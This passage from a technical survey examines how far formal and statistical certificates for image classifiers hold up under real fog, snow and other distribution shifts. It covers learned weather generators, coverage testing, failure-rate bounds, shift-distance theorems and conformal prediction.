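Turning a rotated image back does not recover the original exactly, because interpolation leaves errors. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute a set of images that must include the original. For every pixel, they find the lowest and highest value it could have had, given the received image and a range of possible angles. In their example, one pixel must have been between 0.73 and 1. Repeating the calculation with these narrower ranges tightens them further. If some pixel has no possible value for part of the range of angles, they rule out that part. They then use the remaining set to bound the interpolation error and add enough robustness to pixel noise to absorb it.

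Fischer and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees. The smoothed classifier classified 98% of them correctly, and for 76% of those the method certified that the unrotated digit would get the same answer. The method took about 46 seconds per image. For larger photographs, they report only distributional guarantees. Under rotations of up to 30 degrees, these covered 73% of images from a ten-class version of ImageNet. They checked only ten random angles per image when bounding the error for these photographs, so the guarantee holds against random rotations but not the worst one.

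In principle, the clear image can be recovered by solving the fog equation, which gives J = A − (A − I)/t, but dividing by t magnifies every error. In the earlier example of a dark surface (J = 0.2) in thick fog, the transmission at 60 m is 0.05, so a rounding error of half a step in the stored image becomes an error of ten steps. If the system knows the fog density but can only place the surface between 50 and 70 m away, the original value could be anything from 0 to 0.44. If the surface is 10 m away and its distance is known to within 2 m, the range is 0.14 to 0.26. A method like Fischer and colleagues' might therefore work for a nearby sign, but it would leave distant objects almost undetermined.

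Smoothing can avoid the division because fog densities add up. Suppose the classifier votes over random copies of an image with extra fog, whose density follows an exponential distribution with mean m, and the received image already has fog of density γ. If the classifier had started from the clear photograph, a share e^(−γ/m) of its random copies would have had a density of at least γ, and these would follow the same distribution as the random copies of the received image. A class that wins a share p of the vote on the received image would therefore win at least e^(−γ/m)·p of the vote on the clear photograph, and it is certain to win that vote if this exceeds one half. With m = 0.05 per metre and p = 0.98, the argument holds for fog with a visibility of about 89 m or more. The system would need only an upper limit on γ, but it would also have to know the atmospheric light and the distance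 of every pixel, and it cannot reliably estimate either from a single foggy image.

Because a learned model has no equation to solve, a verifier would have to search over all the pixels of x as well as the code to find every clear image that G could have turned into the received one. This removes the advantage of a short code. Wong and Kolter tried a more practical option on CIFAR-10, training a generator on random pairs of original and corrupted images so that it could start from either. The approximation error rose from 0.006 to 0.010. Their lighting model already works this way, since none of the 25 lightings counts as the original. A verifier could try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every image such a generator makes from the received one, including something close to the clear view. The proof would also have to allow for the approximation error.

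An opaque snowflake removes all information about the pixels behind it, so their original values could be anything from 0 to 1. A few flakes may not matter, because the rest of the sign can still determine the answer. But if settled snow covers the digits on a speed-limit sign, clear photographs showing different limits all fit the received image, so no single answer is right for all of them, whichever generator is used.

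## Whether the learned set contains the real weather

A proof about the learned set S(x) covers real weather only to the extent that S(x) contains W(x), the set of images that real weather could produce of the same scene. The classifier may misclassify images in W(x) that S(x) lacks, even though the proof is correct. S(x) may also contain images that no weather would produce, and the verifier may return one of these as a counterexample.

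*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two problems in testing automated cars. If the simulator is milder than the road, some failures never appear in the test, which gives false confidence. Faults in the simulator itself cause false alarms, and engineers then spend their time on the simulator instead of the car.

Some unrealistic images do no harm. If the generator draws blue snowflakes but the sign stays legible, a good classifier still reads it, and the proof covers more than it needs to. Images are harmful when their correct answer has changed or disappeared, such as when the generator redraws a 30 sign as an 80. If engineers keep training the classifier until the proof succeeds, they will have taught it to read that 80 as a 30.

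A larger set leaves out fewer real images but includes more invalid ones. In a blog post on Wong and Kolter's method, Locus Lab (2020) notes that the set of all possible images, the extreme case, contains every real one but is useless as a specification. Wong and Kolter still prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, so they extended the radius to the farthest code among their held-out pairs.

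### When a proof carries over to real images

A learned set can miss every real image by a little and still support a proof about them, provided that the proof leaves enough room around the set. Suppose that every image x̃ in W(x) lies within a distance r of some image x′ in S(x), and that a verifier proves

f(x′ + δ) = y for every x′ in S(x) and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Any real image x̃ can be written as x′ + δ, where x′ is its neighbour and δ = x̃ − x′. The length of δ is at most r, so the proof applies to x̃, and the classifier labels every real image correctly.

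This argument holds regardless of how the generator works, but both halves of it must measure distance in the same way. Also, r must be the largest distance from any real image to the set, not the average distance.

The extra room allowed by δ requires more computation to verify. Wu and colleagues' verifier searches over a code of eight numbers, and δ adds another 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The specification then no longer has the short input that made the learned model attractive.

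A bound on how fast the classifier's scores can change avoids this search. Suppose the correct class scores at least m higher than every other class everywhere on S(x), and that moving the image by a distance of 1 can reduce this margin by at most L. Then the classifier is also provably correct on every image closer to S(x) than m/L. With m = 2 and L = 4, that distance is 0.5. But L has to hold for the worst possible change, so for a deep network the provable value of L is usually large and the distance small.

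### How large the gap is

For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, Wong and Kolter report an average approximation error of 0.005. Their appendix is ambiguous about whether this is a total or a mean over pixels. The formula there is a plain squared distance, which would put the real image only 0.07 away from the learned set. But the appendix also describes the reported errors as averages over all pixels, and the code in Locus Lab's post computes a mean. The mean is also more plausible, because a distance of 0.07 spread over 3,072 colour values is a third of one step per value on the scale from 0 to 255, about as small as the error from rounding each value to a whole step.

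If 0.005 is a mean square, the Euclidean distance is

√(3,072 × 0.005) ≈ 3.9.

This assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter do not state the range, but this one fits their other CIFAR-10 figures. If they had divided each colour channel by its standard deviation, the distance would be about 1.

A ball of radius 3.9 is very large for an image of this size. It contains every change of up to 18 steps per colour value, as well as changes that turn five whole pixels from black to white. By comparison, the corners of the noise balls of radius 2/255 and 8/255 that verifiers work with on CIFAR-10 are only 0.43 and 1.7 from the centre. Verifiers already fail to certify many images at those radii.

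Randomized smoothing cannot certify a large enough radius either. With 10,000 votes, its radius is at most 3.2 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a radius of 3.9 requires a standard deviation of at least 1.22 in every colour value. That exceeds the whole range from black to white, so the noise would leave hardly anything of the image. Wong and Kolter list certificates at a radius of 3.9, but theirs is a distance between latent codes and is not comparable with the distance of 3.9 between images.

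A better verifier would not solve this, because the enlarged specification can require one image to have two different labels. Fog lowers contrast, and if the colour values of a foggy photograph vary around one shade of grey with a standard deviation below 0.07, a uniform image of that grey lies within 3.9 of the photograph. If this is true of both a photograph of a truck and one of a ship, the two enlarged sets can share the same grey image, as very large noise balls do. The generator has to produce images closer to the real ones so that r can shrink.

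For the lighting model, an error of 0.006 on images of 125 by 187 pixels corresponds to a distance of about 20. When Wong and Kolter trained the model on the same photographs at 500 by 750 pixels, the error rose to 0.009 and the distance to about 100.

All these figures are averages over test images, while the transfer condition requires the maximum. The average could be 0.005 even if the learned set matched 199 of every 200 real images exactly and was as wrong as possible on the last one, with white in place of black. That pattern is unlikely, but the average does not rule it out. The average does imply that at most a quarter of the pairs can have more than four times the average error. r would have to be 7.8 to be sure of covering three quarters of the test pairs.

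A learned model can fail to reproduce exactly even the images it was trained on. For its demonstration, Locus Lab trained a small model on one photograph of a frog and 12 corrupted versions of it, then measured how closely the model could reproduce those 12 versions. The average error was about 0.0017, which is a distance of 2.3. Longer training might reduce the error, since the demonstration used only 300 steps.

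### Why Theorem 1 does not close the gap

Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 bounds the distance between a real image x̃ and the learned set S(x), but only if the model has reached certain thresholds on the pair (x, x̃). Checking this requires x̃, and anyone who has x̃ can measure its distance from S(x) directly. Nobody can check the assumption for weather that hasn't been photographed, so the theorem can't supply r in that case.

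A low training loss over the whole population of pairs does not guarantee that the learned set comes close to the altered image in every real pair, although Wu and colleagues describe the theorem as guaranteeing this when the loss is low enough. The population loss is an average, and the example of 199 good matches and one terrible one shows that an average can be low even when one pair matches badly. Researchers also have to estimate the population loss from a sample, so the estimate applies only to conditions like those in the sample.

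The bound also falls to zero only in an ideal limit, and Wong and Kolter warn that variational autoencoders may be unable to reach it. Away from that limit, the theorem can require a larger radius than the one used, as it did for the lighting model. For a CIFAR-10 pair with the average divergence, it requires a radius above 34 (again with α = ½), while Wong and Kolter used 28.

Good training also does not exclude invalid images. A second theorem in the paper bounds the average error over random codes, but Wong and Kolter point out that the worst error can be arbitrarily large while the average is tiny. They illustrate this with a function that has one narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and extends only 0.0001 to either side of a single code, the average over random codes is about 0.004. Random sampling would almost never hit the spike, but a verifier would find it because it has to account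 for every code.

A search of the CIFAR-10 set for the image farthest from each real one found an average error of 0.17, or a distance of about 23. This figure is hard to interpret because the set is supposed to contain both fog and blur, and a foggy picture is far from a blurred one even if both are realistic.

### What test photographs can establish

Since no theorem supplies r, researchers have to measure coverage on real pairs that they did not use for training. They fix S(x) and r in advance and, for each pair, search for a code z that brings G(x, z) within r of the real image x̃. If they find one, computing the distance confirms that the real image is covered. If they don't, they count a miss, although a better search might have found a suitable code, so the measured coverage can be too low but not too high.

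Let p be the true share of misses among all such pairs. The probability of seeing no miss in n independent pairs is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If the miss rate were 3/n or more, the probability of finding no miss in n pairs would be at most e⁻³, or about 5%. So when a test of n pairs finds no miss, the miss rate is below 3/n at 95% confidence. Testing 1,000 pairs without a miss gives a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million pairs. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

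Researchers can also set r to the largest distance found in n pairs. The share of new pairs that lie farther out is then again below 3/n at 95% confidence, but this r may be too large for any proof to succeed.

Together, the test and the proof bound the classifier's error rate on real weather in certified scenes. Suppose 1,000 pairs produce no miss, and the verifier certifies 40% of scenes over the enlarged set. In a certified scene, the classifier can be wrong only on a real image that lies outside that set. Such images make up at most 0.3% of all pairs, and so at most 0.75% of the pairs from certified scenes.

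A much simpler test gives a similar number. If the classifier correctly labels 1,000 independent photographs of real fog, its error rate in such fog is below 0.3% at the same confidence. This test needs no generator, verifier or matching photographs in clear weather, so the proof is justified only by what it adds. It identifies the particular scenes in which the classifier's answer is safe, and it covers conditions between the photographed ones. The coverage test also doesn't involve the classifier, so engineers can reuse its result each time they retrain the classifier. If they reused the 1,000 test photographs to tune the classifier, the count of errors on them would understate its error rate.

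Both kinds of test depend on the photographs being independent, which is difficult to achieve outdoors. The problem arises even in Wong and Kolter's lighting test, where the 750 photographs show only 30 scenes under 25 lightings each. If the model cannot reproduce the gloss of the tiles in one kitchen, it may fail on many of the 25 photographs of that kitchen. Treating the photographs as independent would give a best possible bound of 0.4%, whereas counting each scene once gives 10%.

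Photographs of the same snowstorm share its wind, temperature and flake size, and often the camera, so it is safer to count storms than frames when estimating how often the generator misses real weather. If the generator cannot draw wet snow that sticks to signs, for example, a thousand frames from a dry snowfall would contain no misses of this kind, while nearly all the frames from a wet one might be misses. If a thousand frames come from 20 storms and none is a miss, this shows with 95% confidence only that misses occur in fewer than about 14% of storms. Showing that they occur in fewer than one storm in a million would require 3 million storms without a miss. A city with 30 snowfalls a year would take 100,000 years to have that many.

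Road testing also requires a very large sample. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and that changing the software can mean collecting the evidence again.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the sample. Suppose wet snow makes up 0.1% of the snow images in a cold inland city. A test of 1,000 independent pairs there has a 37% chance of containing none, so a generator that cannot draw wet snow could pass. On a mild coast where half of the snow is wet, the same generator would miss up to half of the real images. The proofs would still be correct, but the 0.3% bound would no longer apply. A new camera or lens can have a similar effect.

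### Evidence from synthetic and real weather

Nobody seems to have published such a miss rate for photographs of real snow or fog. The available studies mostly test whether artificial weather looks real, or whether networks that do well on it also do well in real weather.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow to match real photographs. Its designers compared photographs taken in bad weather with clear ones and chose two measures of appearance for rain and two for snow. They required each level of artificial weather to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on these measures. This range suits a benchmark of typical weather, but a certificate must also cover the most extreme tenth of images at either end. *CrowdCC* also cautions that matching these measures does not show that networks would keep the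 same ranking in natural weather.

Training on artificial weather brings some benefit in real weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trains networks that locate objects in three dimensions on artificial bad weather, then tests them on K-Radar, a collection of driving data recorded in real conditions, without further training. Over six kinds of bad weather, including fog, sleet and heavy snow, its method scored 2.7 or 3.6 points higher in average precision than its rival L4DR, depending on how the training data had been restricted. This result supports training on artificial data, but it does not measure how many real images lie outside the artificial set.

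The most direct comparison covers semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested each one on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at medium strength, and on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then measured the correlation between the two sets of scores across networks, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

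| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing networks, with exceptions such as fog and night. Artificial fog accounts for only about 12% of the differences between networks in real fog, and artificial frost predicts those differences better than artificial fog does.

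Even the high correlation for snow is weak evidence that a certificate would hold in real snow. If every network scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would be the same. The two tests also used different photographs, so they don't measure how far any real image is from its artificial counterpart.

Images that look realistic do not necessarily affect a network as real weather would. In Ruck and colleagues' study, AI judges found 64% of one rule-based library's fog images convincing, but only 3% of its snow images. In Agnihotri and colleagues' study, rule-based snow predicted real-world performance better than rule-based fog did. The two studies used different software, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Agnihotri and colleagues also note that their snow does not look like real snow to a person.

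Ruck and colleagues found a similar disagreement between two measures of realism. Besides asking the judges, they measured how far the edited images lay from real bad-weather photographs in CLIP's embedding space, using a score that is close to zero for real images. Held-out real photographs scored between 0.2 and 3.2, while the best editing methods scored between 6.3 and 185. At night, the distances were at least 65 times those of real photographs, although the judges accepted 95.8% of the images from the two best editing methods. Some distance is unavoidable because the edited images started as clear-day scenes. Ruck and colleagues trust the judges more and suspect that the embeddings respond too strongly to overall colour and brightness. But a classifier may also respond to overall colour and brightness, so the judges' approval does not show that it would treat an edited image like a real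 one.

The learned set may omit some effects altogether. Ning and colleagues report that editors based on three-dimensional simulation often produce unnatural rain and snow that interact poorly with the scene. Their own model, trained on real video, can show water splashing from tyres. The model's developers made this comparison by eye, but it illustrates an omission that a verifier could not detect.

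Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving and found few that connect image realism to test results. Of the 235, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 (26%) used more than one type of measure, such as the quality of the sensor data together with the behaviour of the car. They stress that reducing one visible difference does not by itself show that a simulated test and a real one would give the same result.

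### Asking people about the generated images

People can check for the other kind of error, invalid images in the learned set, without photographs of real weather. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people judge whether each generated test image still shows the original class, score its realism from 0 to 1, and mark it "unsure" if they cannot decide on the class. The "unsure" label would be useful for weather because, as fog thickens, people eventually can't agree on what a sign shows, and a specification could stop at that point.

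Software is a poor substitute for these judgements. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared two automated checkers with 220 human assessors. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) rejects such checkers because they test only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it still has the right label.

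That study shows how often an apparent failure is a false alarm. The researchers took three kinds of generator and changed their latent codes step by step until a classifier gave the wrong answer. They then showed the resulting images to 364 people, with two people judging each image. For the larger of two step sizes, the table gives the total number of failures found and how many of them people judged to be valid images of the intended class.

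| Images | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Only about a third of the failures were genuine. In most of the others, the image had become unrecognisable or turned into something else, so the classifier had not necessarily made a mistake. These generators create whole images, and the search could change any part of them. A weather model that does not alter the sign should produce a higher share of genuine failures, but there seems to be no comparable study of one.

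The 3/n bound also applies to people's judgements, and independent samples are easy to obtain here because a computer can draw the codes at random. If assessors accept all the images from 3,000 random codes, fewer than 0.1% of the model's random outputs are invalid, at 95% confidence. However, a verifier searches for codes at which the classifier gives the wrong answer, rather than sampling at random, and the generator is more likely to have spoiled the image at those codes. Invalid images can therefore make up most of the counterexamples even if they are a tiny share of the model's random outputs.

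Designers of test sets can remove bad images before using them. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, use object outlines to keep edits from spilling into other parts of the picture. They then discard poor results and use a second segmentation network to exclude doubtful regions from the score. Such a network may also reject difficult but realistic weather. A certifier cannot filter a continuous region of codes image by image, so the filter would have to become part of the specification, giving the verifier another network to analyse. The certificate would then not cover any real weather that the filter wrongly rejected.

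### Inspecting and repairing the model

Supporters of learned specifications can fairly reply to anyone who demands a perfect model of snow that every formal specification is an idealisation. No camera produces noise with the sharp limit of a noise ball, uniform haze ignores distance, and many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Engineers still find such proofs useful. However, it is harder to see what a learned specification leaves out. The formula for uniform haze has no term for distance, so a reader can tell that it will be wrong for a long street, but reading a generator's weights does not reveal its omissions in this way.

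Wu and colleagues' more practical defence is that people can inspect the counterexamples. If the generator is at fault, the image shows which conditions it has learned badly, and its developers can add training data for those conditions. If the classifier misclassifies a believable image, it probably has a weakness, no matter how much other weather the generator leaves out. That weakness is still worth checking outdoors, since Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which only some of the failures found in simulation recurred on the physical system.

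Repair by counterexample works for invalid images because the verifier keeps returning them, but it cannot add a kind of snow missing from the learned set. To add it, researchers have to collect the real photographs that lay too far from the set in the coverage test and train the generator on them.

Repairing the generator changes its weights, and the new weights define a new set S(x). The verifier then has to run all the earlier proofs again. The coverage test also has to start over with pairs that were not used in the repair, since a generator trained on its own misses will do well on them. If 1,000 independent pairs take several winters to collect, each repaired version needs several more winters before anyone can again claim a miss rate below 0.3%.

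## Guarantees about failure rates under a shift in conditions

A network fails the specification whether it is wrong on one image in a million within S(x) or on half of them. Some researchers therefore bound how often the network fails instead of trying to prove something about every image. Most of these bounds require only running the network, so its size hardly matters. But the failure rate is undefined until someone specifies how often each condition occurs.

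### Counting errors on sampled conditions

The simplest way to bound the failure rate with a variation model is to draw latent codes at random, generate an image from each, and count the classifier's errors. If 10,000 random codes for one photograph of a sign produce 20 errors, the observed rate is 0.2%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval puts the true rate below 0.29% at 95% confidence. This bound holds for any classifier and any generator. It applies to single runs of the classifier, unlike a majority-vote certificate, but it doesn't identify the weather in which the classifier fails.

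The failure rate depends heavily on the probability that the model assigns to each condition. For example, a classifier might read a sign correctly whenever visibility is above 60 m and misread it in all thicker fog, where the density β exceeds 0.05 per metre. If the model draws β from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the failure rate is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0045%. If the mean is 0.02, the rate is e^(−2.5), or 8.2%, about 1,800 times as high. Both models can generate the same images, so a verifier would find the same counterexamples for both.

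A learned model of variation takes the probability of each condition from its training data. Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 model was trained on 12 artificial corruptions, so the probability it assigns to fog reflects the mix of corruptions in that dataset, not how often fog occurs in any real place.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. In the first fog model, 10,000 draws have a 64% chance of containing no error. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multi-level splitting to estimate the probability of such rare events. The algorithm draws 10,000 inputs, scores each by how close it comes to causing an error, and keeps the 1,000 that come closest. It copies these until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it further from an error than the furthest of the 1,000 it kept. Then it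 repeats these steps with the new inputs.

In the fog example, if thicker fog always brings the classifier closer to an error, each round moves the samples into thicker fog. After four rounds, the classifier gets about 45% of the samples wrong, and the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.45 = 0.0045%.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of them have counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes and found none for eight of the properties. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can also miss a counterexample if the region containing it has a tiny probability. It produces an estimate without the confidence bound that plain sampling provides.

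### Extrapolating from near misses

*CC-Cert*, by Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), also uses near misses, but to calculate an upper bound. Let d be half the gap between the network's two highest class probabilities on the original image, and let Z be the largest change in any class probability after a random transformation. The label cannot change if Z is less than d. For any positive number t,

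P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td).

Pautov and colleagues estimate the average on the right from 200 random transformations and choose the t that gives the smallest bound. They repeat this 30 times and divide the largest of the 30 results by 0.9 as a precaution. With these 6,000 draws, they report failure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰. Bounding the failure probability by counting errors instead would take at least 10,000 draws to reach 10⁻⁴.

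The extra precision comes from assuming that the distribution of e^(tZ) is positively skewed, with a standard deviation about as large as its mean. Under this assumption, the chance that the reported bound is too low is less than (1/3)³⁰. But a rare, severe failure violates it. Let d be 0.3, and let Z be 0.05 except in one transformation out of 100,000, where it is 0.9. The 6,000 draws have a 94% chance of missing the exception. Every observed Z is then 0.05, so the sample doesn't reveal that the assumption is false, and the formula gives e^(−0.25t)/0.9. Since the algorithm tries values of t up to 10,000, it would report a probability of practically zero when the true value of P(Z ≥ d) is 10⁻⁵.

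On CIFAR-10, *CC-Cert* certified an ordinary classifier at the 10⁻¹⁰ threshold on 47.8% of test images for brightness changes of up to 40%, and on 62.4% for contrast changes of up to 40%. When brightness and contrast varied together, as they usually do when the weather changes, it certified no images, and a grid search found an error for every image.

For combined changes of scale and brightness, *CC-Cert* certified 10.4% of images at the same threshold, but only 10.2% passed the grid search. At least one image with a certified failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ therefore failed at a setting on a coarse grid. This could happen if the failure occurs only at the very edge of the range, or if an assumption is violated. The method was still in use in 2026, when *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* included it as a certification framework.

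### Bounding the shift instead of modelling it

Two papers from 2022 prove a limit on how far a network's accuracy can fall from its level in the original conditions, if the new conditions lie within a stated distance of the old ones. The guarantee covers every change within that distance, so it doesn't require a model of what fog or snow looks like. It also doesn't require photographs of the new conditions.

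*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible average distance between partners when each image from the old conditions is paired with one from the new. Because this is an average, some images may change a great deal as long as others change little.

The network has to randomise its input, as in randomized smoothing, but it classifies only one random copy and takes no vote. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, then

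accuracy in new conditions ≥ accuracy in old conditions − erf(ε/(2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. As in ordinary smoothing, the overlap between the random copies of two partners limits how much the network's accuracy can differ between them. The limit grows ever more slowly with distance, so the average loss is no larger than the loss at the average distance.

For a colour shift, Kumar and colleagues multiply each of the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to a separate power, then rescale the image so that its brightest value is 1. This fairly models a change in the light's overall colour. With σ = 2 and an average shift of ε = 0.5, the formula limits the loss in accuracy to about 10 percentage points, so a network with 85% accuracy keeps at least 75%.

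On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size and 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. Each certificate took about 25 seconds, used 100,000 samples and holds at 99.9% confidence. The size of the shift doesn't matter because a random step removes the information the shift would alter. For colour, this step keeps one randomly chosen channel, rescales it and sets the others to zero. For hue, it rotates all hues by a random angle, so an image and its shifted version give the same distribution of inputs.

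The theorem requires that the shift leave every label unchanged. For colour and similar transformations, two successive changes must also equal a single change whose parameters are their sum, as with brightness shifts in *TSS*. If no colour shift can turn one image into another, Kumar and colleagues set the distance between them to infinity. Since a colour shift can't add falling snow, snow in even one image in a thousand makes the average distance infinite, and the theorem then provides no guarantee.

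Measuring distance in pixels instead would cover snow and every other kind of weather, but the distances are too large for a useful guarantee, as they are for ordinary smoothing. Even with σ = 1, the formula guarantees only that accuracy on CIFAR-10 will fall by no more than 97 points in a light haze that raises every colour value by 0.08. Kumar and colleagues suggest studying weather patterns in future work, since fixed distances may not suit them.

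### A bound for any network

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* by Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) needs no added noise and treats the network as a black box. It measures the shift by the Hellinger distance, which compares how probable each image is under the old and new conditions. If p and q are the two probability densities,

H² = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)².

H is 0 if the conditions are identical and 1 if no image can occur in both. For a network with error rate e in the old conditions, the error rate at any Hellinger distance up to ρ is at most

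e + 2(1 − ρ²)·√(ρ²(2 − ρ²))·√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e),

provided that ρ² is at most 1 − √e. With e = 5%, the bound is 12.9% for ρ = 0.1, 36.9% for ρ = 0.3 and 66.0% for ρ = 0.5. In practice e comes from a finite test set, so Weber and colleagues add a statistical correction. They computed bounds at 99% confidence for EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, on ImageNet, where earlier methods could not give meaningful ones.

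For example, if fog goes from 1% of images to 10% and nothing else changes, ρ is 0.156 and the bound on the error rate is 18.7%. Someone who knew that only the share of fog had changed could give a tighter bound of 13.6%, which is what the error rate would rise to from 5% if the network misread every foggy image. The 18.7% bound is higher because it also covers every other shift of the same size.

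### Measuring the distance

In both theorems, the user must supply ε or ρ. Weber and colleagues mention the change from day to night as an example of a shift but admit that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is "largely an open problem". A finite set of photographs, treated as a distribution, is at Hellinger distance 1 from any continuous distribution. The user would therefore have to estimate how probable every possible image is, which requires another learned model.

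The Wasserstein distance is easier to bound when matched pairs exist, because the average distance between the two images in each pair is an upper bound on it, apart from sampling error. With unmatched collections, the estimate can be far too high. For example, two sets of 1,000 street photographs from the same sunny week contain different scenes, so even the best matching pairs images whose pixels differ greatly, although the conditions are the same. A certificate based on this overestimate would be valid but would guarantee nothing useful.

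The Hellinger bound also has difficulty with new weather. If a share b of the new images show a condition that never occurred before, and everything else stays the same, then ρ² = 1 − √(1 − b). For a network that previously made no errors, the bound on the failure rate is then exactly b, which is the rate if the network gets every image of the new condition wrong.

This pessimism was justified in one of Weber and colleagues' experiments. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the label, then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. The classifier had learned to rely on colour and failed on the swapped digits, so the bound was close to the true error. The bound would be the same even for a good classifier that handled much of the new fog correctly.

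### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a network return a set of possible answers instead of one and controls how often the set contains the right answer. It needs a calibration set of labelled images that were not used in training. For each image, a score measures how badly the correct label fits the network's output, for example 1 minus the probability the network gives that label.

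With 999 calibration images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If the threshold is 0.8, the prediction set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. The set may contain only "30" for a clear sign, but both "30" and "80" for a sign in fog.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This requires no assumption about the network. But if the calibration images come from summer and the new one from a snowstorm, its score will probably be unusually high, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

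Weighting the calibration images can correct for a known shift. If fog makes up 1% of the calibration images and 10% of the new ones, each foggy calibration image gets a weight of 10 (10%/1%) and each clear one a weight of 0.91 (90%/99%). The weighted scores then determine the threshold. This method assumes that the right label for a given image stays the same and that the ratios are correct, and Aolaritei and colleagues note that accurate ratios can be hard to estimate. With 999 calibration images, only about ten would be foggy, so those ten would have to represent all the fog. Weighting also can't account for a kind of weather that is missing from the calibration set.

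For unknown shifts, Aolaritei and colleagues allow any new distribution within a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, meaning that a share ρ of images may change arbitrarily and the rest by a small amount. They show that such a shift in the images produces the same kind of shift in the scores, which are single numbers. If most scores can rise by at most ε, they set the threshold by taking a higher-ranked calibration score and adding ε. For 90% coverage with ρ = 5% and ε = 0.02, the threshold would be the 950th of the 999 scores plus 0.02. Once ρ reaches 10%, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage, and the network has to return every class. They tested the method on MNIST, ImageNet and, for real shifts, photographs from wildlife cameras.

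Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, combine weighting with training that brings scores from the old and new conditions closer together. On six datasets, this reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2%, and the prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies Lévy–Prokhorov balls to safe planning.

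Ordinary conformal coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set may give less coverage than a 90% target. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves a coverage guarantee for Lévy–Prokhorov shifts that holds with high probability for the calibration set drawn. The guarantee still assumes that the new conditions lie within the stated Lévy–Prokhorov ball.

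A user could estimate ρ by photographing the same scenes in both conditions and counting how often the score rises by more than ε. But this requires labelled photographs of the new weather, and anyone who has those can use them as the calibration set and avoid the shift. The robust methods are most useful when no such photographs exist, but then the user has to guess ε and ρ.

### Calibrating a verifier's bounds

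A verifier can also certify larger noise balls if the guarantee only has to be probabilistic. *PROVEN* (2018) does this by starting from an ordinary verifier's bounds and accepting 99.99% confidence instead of 100%.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses conformal prediction. It trains a small substitute network to imitate the large one over the input region, and a verifier computes a set containing all of the substitute's outputs. The method then measures how much the two networks differ on random calibration inputs and enlarges the set by one of the largest differences. If the substitute always scores the correct class at least 0.4 above its rival, and the calibrated difference in that margin is 0.3, the large network's margin is at least 0.1 for most inputs.

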